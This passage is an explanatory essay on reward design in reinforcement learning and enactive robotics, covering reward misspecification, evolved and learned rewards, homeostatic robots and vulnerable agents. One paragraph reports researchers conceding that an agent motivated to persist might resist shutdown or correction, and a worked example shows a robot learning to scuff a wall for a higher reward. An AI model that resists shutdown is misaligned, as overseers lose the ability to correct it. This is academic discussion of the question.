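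Plan A is better than plan B because B exceeds the limit. But if the robot takes half its days off under either plan, B stays within the limit and makes more deliveries, so B is better. Mixing both plans with the same alternative has reversed the preference, so this goal violates the independence condition. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such limits can also violate continuity.

Hamidi and Deacon (2026) apply this argument to animals in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. They accept that having many needs does not refute the reward hypothesis, since a drive function like Keramati and Gutkin's combines them into one number. They object that a body has lethal limits, so its needs are requirements to satisfy rather than quantities to maximise. For example, an animal might gather food while keeping its risk of death below some level.

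That example breaks independence, but lethal limits alone do not. Yoshida and colleagues' four-legged animal had such limits and learned to stay alive from a single reward. A limit on what actually happens can be built into the reward or into the rules for when a life ends. Only a limit on an average or a probability breaks independence.

The completeness condition raises a more philosophical problem. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. Someone who finds the two equally good should choose the walk if it becomes slightly nicer. Someone who finds them incomparable might have no preference even then, and no reward can represent that. The paper urges researchers to know what they exclude by using rewards and to consider other ways of describing goals, though it doesn't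 recommend giving up rewards.

Vamplew and colleagues also make a practical argument, which seems stronger than the ones about what a reward can express. A taxi that learns about safety and punctuality separately can adapt almost immediately when the operator's priorities change, but one that has only received a combined score has to learn again, because that score doesn't show how much each objective contributed.

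Silver and colleagues had already argued against using several rewards, on the grounds that methods for special cases do not usually generalise. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with only one entry. That is mathematically correct, but an agent with several rewards still has to choose one action. It needs a rule for settling conflicts between the rewards, and somebody has to specify that rule or find a way for the agent to learn it.

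### Writing the reward correctly

A goal can be hard to write down correctly even when it is possible to express. In the study by Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues, drive functions act as a reward, and language models often got them wrong for the task of stacking cylinders. A correct drive function for that task can be based on the cylinders' sizes and positions.

People also find it hard to choose the sizes of rewards and penalties. Abel and colleagues cite the difficulty of setting a penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. The cup robot receives a reward of 1 for delivering the cup and has a discount factor of 0.99. Suppose it can shorten its trip from 15 steps to 12 by scraping past a wall. This raises the discounted reward from 0.860 to 0.886, a gain of 0.026. If the designer sets the penalty for a scuff at 0.02, the robot will learn to scuff the wall, but at 0.04 it will learn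 to go round. Few designers would know in advance that the choice between 0.02 and 0.04 matters.

Even a reward that looks obviously right can encourage behaviour slightly different from what the designer wants. Abel and colleagues used a textbook grid with a reward of +1 at a flag and −1 at a fire. The agent slips 35% of the time, moving at right angles to the direction it chose. The researchers specified two acceptable policies, both extremely cautious. Next to the fire, these policies choose a safe direction and rely on a slip to move the agent forwards.

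Their algorithm produced a reward for which these policies were best, and the agent quickly learned one of them. With the ordinary reward for the flag and the fire, the agent's final policy came close to the acceptable ones but did not quite match them, on average over 50 runs. The ordinary reward gave risk less weight than this designer wanted, though it wasn't wrong in any absolute sense.

A designer also has to know where the agent will work. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A reward that works in one house may therefore need changing in another, even when the task is the same.

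Giving rewards by hand introduces another error. According to research that Abel and colleagues cite, people tend to base their rewards on how the learner is behaving overall, not only on its latest action. Suppose a trainer praises a clumsy robot for reaching the kitchen but stops once it does this reliably. A learner that treats each reward as a judgement of its latest action would lower its estimate of the value of reaching the kitchen.

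### Searching for a reward

A reward can also be correct but hard to learn from. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) distinguished between the reward an agent learns from and the fitness score they gave its whole life. They listed thousands of possible rewards and tested each one to find which produced the agents with the highest fitness. This search stands in for evolution, though they did not simulate mutation or reproduction.

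In the first experiment, the agent lived for 75,000 steps in a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. One corner had food and another had water, and these corners differed from one life to the next. Eating stopped the agent's hunger for one step and added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but the agent could not eat while it was thirsty. After drinking, the agent became thirsty again with a probability of 0.1 per step.

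Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each of which gave a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. This was the best one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the first row matters most. When a hungry agent drinks, its reward rises by 0.04, although the drink itself adds nothing to its fitness. Every reward that outperformed the best reward based on eating alone penalized thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04 and fell quickly on either side. Some other rewards made agents drink so much that they didn't eat often enough.

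The simplest reward based on fitness gave a positive number for eating and 0 for everything else, and it did very badly. Singh and colleagues suggest that a reward of 0 doesn't push the agent to try new actions. The agent starts with estimates close to 0 for every action, and a small negative reward would soon make the actions it has tried look worse than the others, so it would try something new.

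A penalty for thirst also gives the agent immediate feedback that drinking was useful. An agent rewarded only for eating has to learn this from a later meal on the other side of the grid. With unlimited time, the learning algorithm should find the best policy for either reward, but a lifetime of 75,000 steps may be too short.

The other experiment had two boxes, again placed in corners that varied from life to life. A closed box contained food, which escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. In one version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so it couldn't gain any fitness during that time.

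The search covered 54,000 rewards. The best one for this version gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, so opening a box was rewarding even when it was empty. Agents with this reward practised opening boxes during the first half of their lives and ate at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning at that point. A psychologist watching the first group open empty boxes might call them curious or playful.

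The search found a reward that reflected what stayed the same in every life, such as the usefulness of water or of opening boxes. Each agent then learned where the water and boxes were. But Singh and colleagues had chosen the measure of fitness, the environments and the features that a reward could depend on. In the first experiment, rewards could depend only on hunger and thirst.

Their method also requires many steps. Testing each of the 3,240 rewards for one life takes 243 million steps in total, and they ran many lives for each reward. A physical robot that took one action per second, like the robot dog, would need nearly eight years to finish one life with every reward.

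Singh also co-wrote *Reward is Enough*, and his earlier experiments don't contradict it. But they do show that the best reward for a learner doesn't have to directly measure what someone wants the learner to do.

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation in which reward functions evolve in a population of agents that must hunt for food. Each agent inherits a reward function from its parent and learns from that reward during its life. Whether it dies or has offspring depends on its age and energy. The researchers expected reward functions to become more common if they helped the population grow. They specified the rules for birth and death, but they didn't score or rank the agents or pick the parents.

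### Rewards learned from human examples

For robots that people want to use, researchers can learn a reward from human examples instead of evolving one. Inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, infers a reward from demonstrations. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) also cites work that learns rewards from people's preferences, from models that predict video and from demonstrations that involve touch.

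More recently, researchers have tried to train one reward model for many robots and tasks. *Robometer* (2026) presents a vision-language model that estimates a robot's progress in every frame of a video and labels whether the robot has succeeded. The model is trained partly on comparisons between whole attempts, which are useful because a person can often tell which of two attempts went better without being able to score either.

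*RoboReward* (2026) tests 22 vision-language models as judges that score each attempt when it ends, across many different tasks and real robots. It argues for a general judge because reinforcement learning on real robots has depended on people to supply rewards or on hand-written reward functions, which has limited its use. Researchers have tried learning rewards instead, but they have typically trained each reward model for one robot set-up.

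People specify such a reward indirectly, through the videos and labels they provide, rather than by writing a formula. Their mistakes in this data therefore affect the reward.

Another approach keeps the formula but has a language model write it. *REvolve* (2024) describes how an earlier system, Eureka, generated several reward functions, then repeatedly picked the best and made variations of it. *REvolve* argues that this greedy search can settle too early on one kind of reward, and proposes an evolutionary search instead. Both searches need a test of which reward led to better behaviour. A person or another model has to supply this test, which has the same role as the fitness score in the experiments by Singh and colleagues.

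### Does this end the regress?

Even if evolution supplies the reward, the question remains where the standard for selecting rewards came from. Hamidi and Deacon trace this regress back several stages. An engineer gives an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent its reward, so in their view the agent borrows its standard of success from the engineer. Adding curiosity doesn't solve this, because it replaces one human-designed objective with another. The robot dog's learning progress is open to the same criticism. In homeostatic theories, reward comes from set points, but the set points then have to be explained by evolution.

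Hamidi and Deacon argue that evolution cannot be the final stage either, because it requires living things that already maintain and copy themselves. They look for an explanation in thermodynamics, the physics of energy and disorder. Many orderly physical processes use up the conditions that keep them going, as a candle flame uses up its wax. Their proposal, autogenesis, combines two such processes:

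1. A group of molecules speed up one another's production. Left alone, they would use up their ingredients or drift apart.
2. The same reactions also produce molecules that assemble themselves into a container.
3. The container forms around the reacting molecules, which keeps them together and stops the reaction from running away.
4. If the container breaks, the reaction can start again and rebuild it.

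The resulting unit can succeed or fail at preserving itself, and nobody outside it has to define success. On this account, heredity comes later, when some molecules start to act as a template for rebuilding the unit.

Hamidi and Deacon also question whether evolution maximises anything. In some open-ended evolutionary algorithms, anything that passes a minimum test of viability survives, and the program doesn't rank the survivors. Grass and grasshoppers likewise both persist, though neither is a better solution than the other. Vamplew and colleagues, by contrast, describe evolution as optimising reproductive fitness, although they agree that it produces animals with many separate objectives. If Hamidi and Deacon are right, Singh and colleagues' fitness score is a poor model of evolution, and the system with births and deaths is a closer one.

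The comparison with grass also shows a weakness in their case against the reward hypothesis. The hypothesis is about the preferences of one agent or its designer. The lack of a ranking between two species does not show that either species, or any single animal, has incomplete preferences.

Autogenesis might end the regress in living things, because self-preservation gives a system something to succeed or fail at without a designer. It is still a proposal, and Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge that they have not shown how it would produce evolution-like learning in a brain. They also acknowledge that a minimal self-maintaining unit is far from enough to explain human agency.

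A machine's designer can specify a reward, or instead specify a fitness score for choosing rewards, or rules of birth and death that select rewards without a score. With each option, the designer specifies less about which outcomes the agent will pursue, so more of its goals can come from experience, but the search takes longer and the designer has less control over the result. An engineer might one day build a robot that maintains itself as Hamidi and Deacon describe. That robot would not need a reward for staying intact, but the engineer would still need a way to get it to do other tasks, such as fetching a cup.

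## How embodied robotics and reinforcement learning explain the same goals

When a household robot's battery runs low, it stops its work, crosses two rooms and parks on its charger. Reinforcement learning and embodied robotics can both explain this trip, but their explanations differ on what causes it and on whether reaching the charger matters to the robot itself.

### One trip to the charger

A reinforcement-learning explanation starts with the reward. Suppose the cup robot gets 1 for delivering a cup, which ends the attempt, and nothing for charging. A delivery takes 15 steps, and charging first adds 20 steps but makes sure the battery lasts. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two choices have these values:

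| Chance that the battery lasts without charging | Deliver now | Charge first |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.70 |

The robot does better if it charges whenever the chance falls below about 82%. It can learn this from the reward for cups alone, in which case the charger becomes a subgoal. A designer could also reward charging directly, with a drive that grows as the battery empties, as in the simulated animals.

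An embodied explanation starts with the robot's body and surroundings. Suppose the charger gives off infrared light, and the robot has a light sensor on each side of its front. Each sensor speeds up the wheel on the opposite side, so a light on the left speeds up the right wheel and turns the robot left, towards the light. A drop in battery voltage switches these connections on. The charger's funnel-shaped dock corrects the robot's alignment over the last few centimetres. As in Brooks's layered robots, the robot reaches the charger through the wiring, wheels, light and funnel working together, without storing the charger's position or the value of getting there.

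Both explanations can be true of the same robot. If a learning algorithm arrived at the crossed wiring because it led to reward, the reward explains why the robot has that wiring, and the wiring and the dock explain how the robot gets home. In a real case studied by the roboticist Dario Floreano, an evolutionary process produced neural networks that steered a miniature robot home to recharge its battery. When the environment changed, the population of networks readapted quickly without losing what it had already acquired. The selection process explains why these networks exist, but finding out how one of them gets the robot home requires studying that network in its surroundings.

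### Who judges the trip

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) compare reinforcement learning with "enactive" approaches. Enactivists hold that perceiving and acting are one activity, and that things matter to an agent because it must maintain itself. Sutton sees something missing from reinforcement learning even though he proposed the reward hypothesis.

They ask two questions about any system. Can it evaluate its own behaviour? And does the standard it uses come from the system itself? The table gives their answers, with the charger as an example:

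| Kind of system | How it would judge a trip to the charger | Evaluates itself? | Own standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | A person labels the correct movement for each image | No | No |
| Symbolic planning | It checks whether the statement "the robot is on the charger" is true | Only by a fixed check | No |
| Feedback control | It measures the remaining distance at each moment | Yes, for the present moment | No |
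| Reinforcement learning | It estimates what the trip will lead to | Yes, over time | No |

The difference between the last two rows shows up when a sofa blocks the way. Suppose the robot is 2 metres from the charger, and the way round the sofa first takes it 3 metres away. A controller that tracks straight-line distance registers this as getting worse. A reinforcement learner that knows the route doesn't, because it compares the values of successive situations. The usual measure is the temporal-difference error:

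δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward for the step and V is the estimated value of a situation. Suppose docking earns 1 and the robot is ten steps away, so V is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904. A good step along the detour leaves it nine steps away, where V is 0.914. The error is then 0.99 × 0.914 − 0.904, which is 0, so the trip is going as expected. If the robot skids and ends up 11 steps away, V is 0.895 and the error is −0.018, so the robot registers the setback before any reward arrives.

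But the robot learned those values from a reward its designer wrote. If the designer had rewarded parking under the piano, the same calculation would count a turn towards the charger as a setback. Rafiee and Sutton therefore conclude that reinforcement learning meets the first condition but not the second. They think active inference, learning progress and relabelled goals make the standard depend more on the agent, but none achieves full autonomy in the enactive sense.

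The claim that language models, like supervised learning systems, cannot evaluate their own outputs without an external signal seems too strong. Agent 10 on the simulated island found a miscount in its own juggling record. It relied on timings from the island, but nobody had told it that the count was wrong.

Rafiee and Sutton leave open what self-maintenance would mean for a machine but suggest three candidates: battery state, hardware integrity and learned competence. The choice would change what a household robot does. A robot that maintains its charge would go to the nearest charger. One that protects its hardware might avoid that charger if the contacts spark, and one that preserves its skills might use some of its charge to practise.

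### The enactive case

Enactivists look to living things to explain the standards by which something is good or bad for a system. An organism is "autopoietic": it continually produces and maintains its own parts. A bacterium that can't get food eventually breaks down, so food is good for it by a standard that nobody wrote. A robot with a flat battery stops, but its parts stay intact and it can carry on once somebody plugs it in, so the flat battery is mainly a problem for its owner.

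Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, argues that this kind of autonomy lets an agent regulate its interactions with its surroundings by a norm, because those interactions can go well or badly for it. He calls this regulation sense-making and regards it as the hallmark of cognition. On this view, a bacterium that swims towards sugar is making sense of its surroundings, whereas the robot's crossed wiring only turns it towards a light.

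The criticism applies to embodied robotics as well as to reinforcement learning. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) object that a robot can have a body and be closely coupled to its surroundings while its designer still defines and controls what it values. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) take up the proposal that engineers should instead create the conditions in which an agent generates its own values.

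A robot may not need a metabolism for that. Kiverstein and colleagues focus on a less demanding option, "sensorimotor autonomy", in which stable patterns of sensing and acting sustain themselves and provide the basis for values and norms. Di Paolo similarly asks whether a habit could count as an autonomous identity beyond the organism. Suppose each trip a robot makes to its charger strengthens the connections that produced it, and unused connections fade. The habit then lasts only if the robot keeps repeating it, so a blocked hallway that prevents the trip threatens the habit.

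A robot could develop a habit of circling a table leg until its battery died. Each lap would strengthen the connections that produce the habit, so the habit would meet its own standard of sustaining itself even as it drained the battery. Even if habits can supply norms, something still has to settle conflicts between a habit and the needs of the body that carries it out.

The origin of a standard may not matter so much, since an animal didn't choose its set point for body temperature any more than a robot chose its reward. Enactivists answer that the animal will cease to exist if its temperature goes too far wrong, whoever or whatever set the limit. An engineer could give a robot something similar to lose, for example by storing everything it has learned in memory that a flat battery erases, so that missing the charger would destroy its skills. But the robot would still fall short of the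 strict definition because it wouldn't produce its own parts, and the engineer would still have chosen the arrangement.

### A light-seeker with its vision reversed

Di Paolo had earlier tested whether keeping itself stable could help a simulated robot recover a lost skill. *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000) describes robots that move towards lights, a behaviour called phototaxis. The experiment draws on the ideas of the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who connected adaptation with internal stability. It went as follows:

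1. Each robot had a neural network whose cells were meant to keep their activity within set bounds. When a cell's activity went out of bounds, the connections around it became able to change.
2. A simulated evolutionary process selected robots that approached one light after another over a long period while keeping their cells within bounds.
3. Di Paolo then reversed the robots' vision, so that a light on the left appeared to be on the right.

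A simplified robot shows why reversed vision is so disruptive. Suppose the robot turns towards the side with the higher sensor reading. A light on the left gives readings of 6 on the left and 4 on the right, so the robot turns towards the light. Reversed vision swaps the readings, so the robot turns away. To recover, it has to turn towards the side with the lower reading.

At first, Di Paolo's robots lost the ability to approach lights. In most cases this also pushed their cells out of bounds, and the connections began to change. After a long period of poor performance, the robots adapted and approached lights again. They also eventually adapted to other disruptions, such as drastic changes in the strength of their sensors and motors.

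The rule for changing connections depended only on the activity of the cells, not on distance from the light. A reinforcement learner could also relearn its steering, but only if it still received a reward for reaching lights. In Di Paolo's robots, internal stability took the place of a reward, which counts in favour of the enactive account.

However, a network could in principle become stable without making the robot seek light, for example while the robot drove in circles in the dark, and its connections would then stop changing. Evolution selected for both stability and light-seeking, which probably favoured networks that linked them. Like a reward, selection therefore supplied an outside standard, but it did so before the test began. The qualifier "in most cases" also matters, because the rule didn't change a robot's connections if reversed vision left its cells within bounds.

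The experiment supports the claim that an agent can repair goal-directed behaviour by restoring its own stability. It is much weaker evidence that light mattered to the robots because they had to maintain themselves. The designer chose the bounds for their cells, and a cell that exceeded them didn't fall apart. Di Paolo called the results promising but preliminary, and he extended the models in 2010.

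In *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions*, Santos, Husbands and Froese used a similar agent to ask whether, after adapting to reversed vision, it copes in the same way as before when normal vision returns. This matters for any robot that must handle more than one situation, since adapting to one could make it worse at another.

### Does a vulnerable body lead to care?

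Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that agents that can be damaged and can die will cope better with new situations and will come to care for others.

The argument starts from two conditions named after ideas of the philosopher Martin Heidegger. The first, "being-in-the-world", is that the agent's sensors, motors and policy are part of the environment, so events can change them. For instance, a fall can crack a camera. The second, "being-towards-death", is that the agent drifts towards states from which it can never recover unless it acts. Most simulations lack the second condition because they reset the agent after each failure.

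An agent in this position needs to keep its options open. Christov-Moore and colleagues express this through "empowerment", a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. In a fully predictable world, it is log₂ n, where n is the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. A robot that can move to any of four squares has an empowerment of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If its battery is flat, every command has the same result, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0. A robot that acts to preserve its empowerment therefore has a reason to charge, even if it gets no reward for charging. But it has to look far enough ahead, because a robot with enough power for one more step still has 2 bits of empowerment over that step.

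From here the argument reaches its two conclusions:

- **Generalisation.** To keep its options open in changing conditions, the agent needs to know what causes what, including how its own sensors and motors might fail. Such knowledge carries over to new places better than fixed responses do.
- **Care.** Other agents can increase or reduce the agent's options. It therefore pays to keep helpful partners alive and able to act. An agent may even come to treat a reliable partner as an extension of itself, because the partner's behaviour is predictable and coordinated with its own.

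The evidence for care is mixed. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite Yoshida and Man's experiment, in which an agent with food rarely fed its hungry partner unless the designers added the partner's drive to its own. All the agents had bodily needs and could die, so vulnerability alone was not enough to produce care. But the experiment didn't fully test the argument, because the partner could do nothing useful in return.

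In one simulation, an agent gave up some of its own freedom of action so that a pet could move around more. The agent had no explicit objective to help the pet. It acted to maximise the variety of its future actions and states, and the designers had included the pet's states in the state description. The pet's movement probably added to that variety, in which case the designers had again linked the agent's objective to helping the pet.

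A reinforcement-learning researcher could reply that a reward can encode vulnerability. Christov-Moore and colleagues make this reply easier because they use reinforcement learning as their own framework. They list ways to build vulnerable agents in simulation, such as making a camera's sharpness depend on stored energy or motors weaken with use. Yoshida and colleagues' four-legged animal had already learned from a reward to stay alive.

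The designer may not need a special reward for avoiding damage. Suppose a collision permanently blurs the cup robot's camera, and the robot then delivers fewer cups. Over a long enough working life, a reward for delivering cups gives the robot a reason to protect its camera. This answers the claim that reinforcement learning can't deal with fragile bodies, but it doesn't settle the question of standards, because the robot still protects its camera for a reward that someone else chose.

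Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist being switched off or corrected. But they think a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that shared vulnerability might make an agent easier to correct. They don't offer an experiment comparing the two kinds of agent.

### How a goal changes what there is to perceive

In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the designer first defines the possible states of the world, and a reward function then assigns a number to each. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025), Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon propose that an agent's goal determines which states it distinguishes.

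Their example is a person choosing among six routes from home to a park. If the only goal is to reach the park, all six are equivalent, and the walker can treat them as one state. If the walker also wants coffee on the way, the routes divide into two states, those that pass a café and those that don't, even though the streets and the walker's eyesight haven't changed.

The formal version defines an experience as a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal as a preference ranking of probability distributions over experiences. Distributions that rank equally make up one "telic state", from the Greek *telos* (end or purpose). If only reaching the park matters, a walker who always takes the shortest route and one who picks a route at random are in the same telic state.

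This also measures how far an agent is from its goal. Suppose two of the six routes pass the café, and the walker picks a route at random. The chance of getting coffee is 1/3 on each walk and (1/3)ᴺ on N walks in a row. Since (1/3)ᴺ equals e^(−N ln 3), the chance of getting coffee every time shrinks exponentially at a rate of ln 3, or about 1.10, per walk. That rate is the "telic distance" between the walker's current policy and one that always gets coffee. Learning reduces the distance by making the café routes more likely.

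If Amir and colleagues are right, perception and reward can't be completely separate. A robot with a low battery that could use either a wall socket or its charger would group the two together and separate them from a lamp. While carrying a cup, it might treat all three as obstacles. This fits the enactive idea that an agent encounters its surroundings in terms of what matters to it. But the proposal keeps internal representations, which the strongest enactive views reject, and Amir and colleagues describe it as a middle ground.

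The separation is also less strict in trained robots than in the standard model. In π0.5, the robot model that Zhang and colleagues studied, the instruction already affected what the network extracted from the picture.

The proposal keeps part of the separation, because Amir and colleagues assume that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, which it needs to predict which experiences a policy will produce. The walker has to know which streets lead past the café before using the goal to group the routes. An agent that discarded every distinction irrelevant to its current goal would struggle when the goal changed.

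If an agent's goal determines what it values, using those values to choose the goal would be circular. To address this problem, Amir and colleagues suggest choosing a goal partly by whether the agent can reach all the telic states the goal creates through limited changes to its policy. At the start of a chess game, "checkmate the king" fails this test for most players because they can't plan that far ahead, but "control the centre" is more manageable. The researchers' algorithm modifies a goal by adding intermediate states between the agent's present behaviour and any state that is too far away. Because it starts from an existing goal, the algorithm explains how an agent might refine a goal better than it explains where the original goal came from.

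### Disagreements that experiments could settle

Some of these disputes are about what causes a robot's behaviour, and experiments could settle them. Suppose an experimenter disconnects the charger's power but leaves its infrared light on. A robot with fixed crossed wiring will keep docking whenever its battery is low. One that continues to learn values should stop after enough visits that bring no charge. The test would identify the mechanism in that robot but wouldn't refute either tradition, since embodied robots can learn and reinforcement learners can acquire reflexes.

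Di Paolo's experiment would be more informative with additional groups. Each would start with the same light-seeking skill and then have its vision reversed:

| Condition after the reversal | What a recovery would suggest |
|---|---|
| Cells can go out of bounds, and there is no reward | Stability can replace reward, as in the original experiment |
| The experimenter holds every cell within bounds | Something other than instability causes the recovery |
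| Connections change at random times, whatever the cells are doing | Any change will do if it goes on long enough |
| The robot learns only from a reward for approaching light | Reward can repair the skill, and at a speed that can be compared |

A further group could evolve without any selection for stable cells. If it recovered just as well, selecting for stability would have added little.

To test whether vulnerability improves generalisation, researchers could train two robots in the same house, on the same tasks and with the same penalty for collisions. Collisions would also damage one robot's sensors. If that robot did better in unfamiliar houses, it would have learned something from the damage that it didn't learn from the penalty. If the two did equally well, encoding vulnerability in the reward would be enough for this kind of generalisation.

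A test of care could start with a partner that helps the agent find power and later loses the ability to help. An agent that helps its partner only to preserve its own options should stop then. One that has come to treat the partner as part of itself might continue, at least for a while. The designers would have to leave the partner's needs out of the agent's reward to avoid repeating the ambiguity in the earlier work.

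Amir and colleagues make a testable prediction about tasks in which an animal must visit several places in order, within certain time limits, to get food. They expect an agent with telic states to learn such a task faster than an agent that learns only from the reward, because the first agent's goal already specifies which visits and intervals to remember. A fair comparison would have to give both agents the same information about the task, since the first might otherwise learn faster only because it had received better instructions.

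None of these experiments could show whether the goal of reaching the charger is really the robot's own, because people who agree about the robot's wiring, its learned values and every trip it will make could still disagree about what counts as a goal. If a goal is a set of outcomes that an agent acts to bring about, a robot that reliably finds its charger from anywhere in the house can have that goal, no matter who wrote the reward. The robot doesn't have one if a goal must also come from the agent's need to keep itself in existence.
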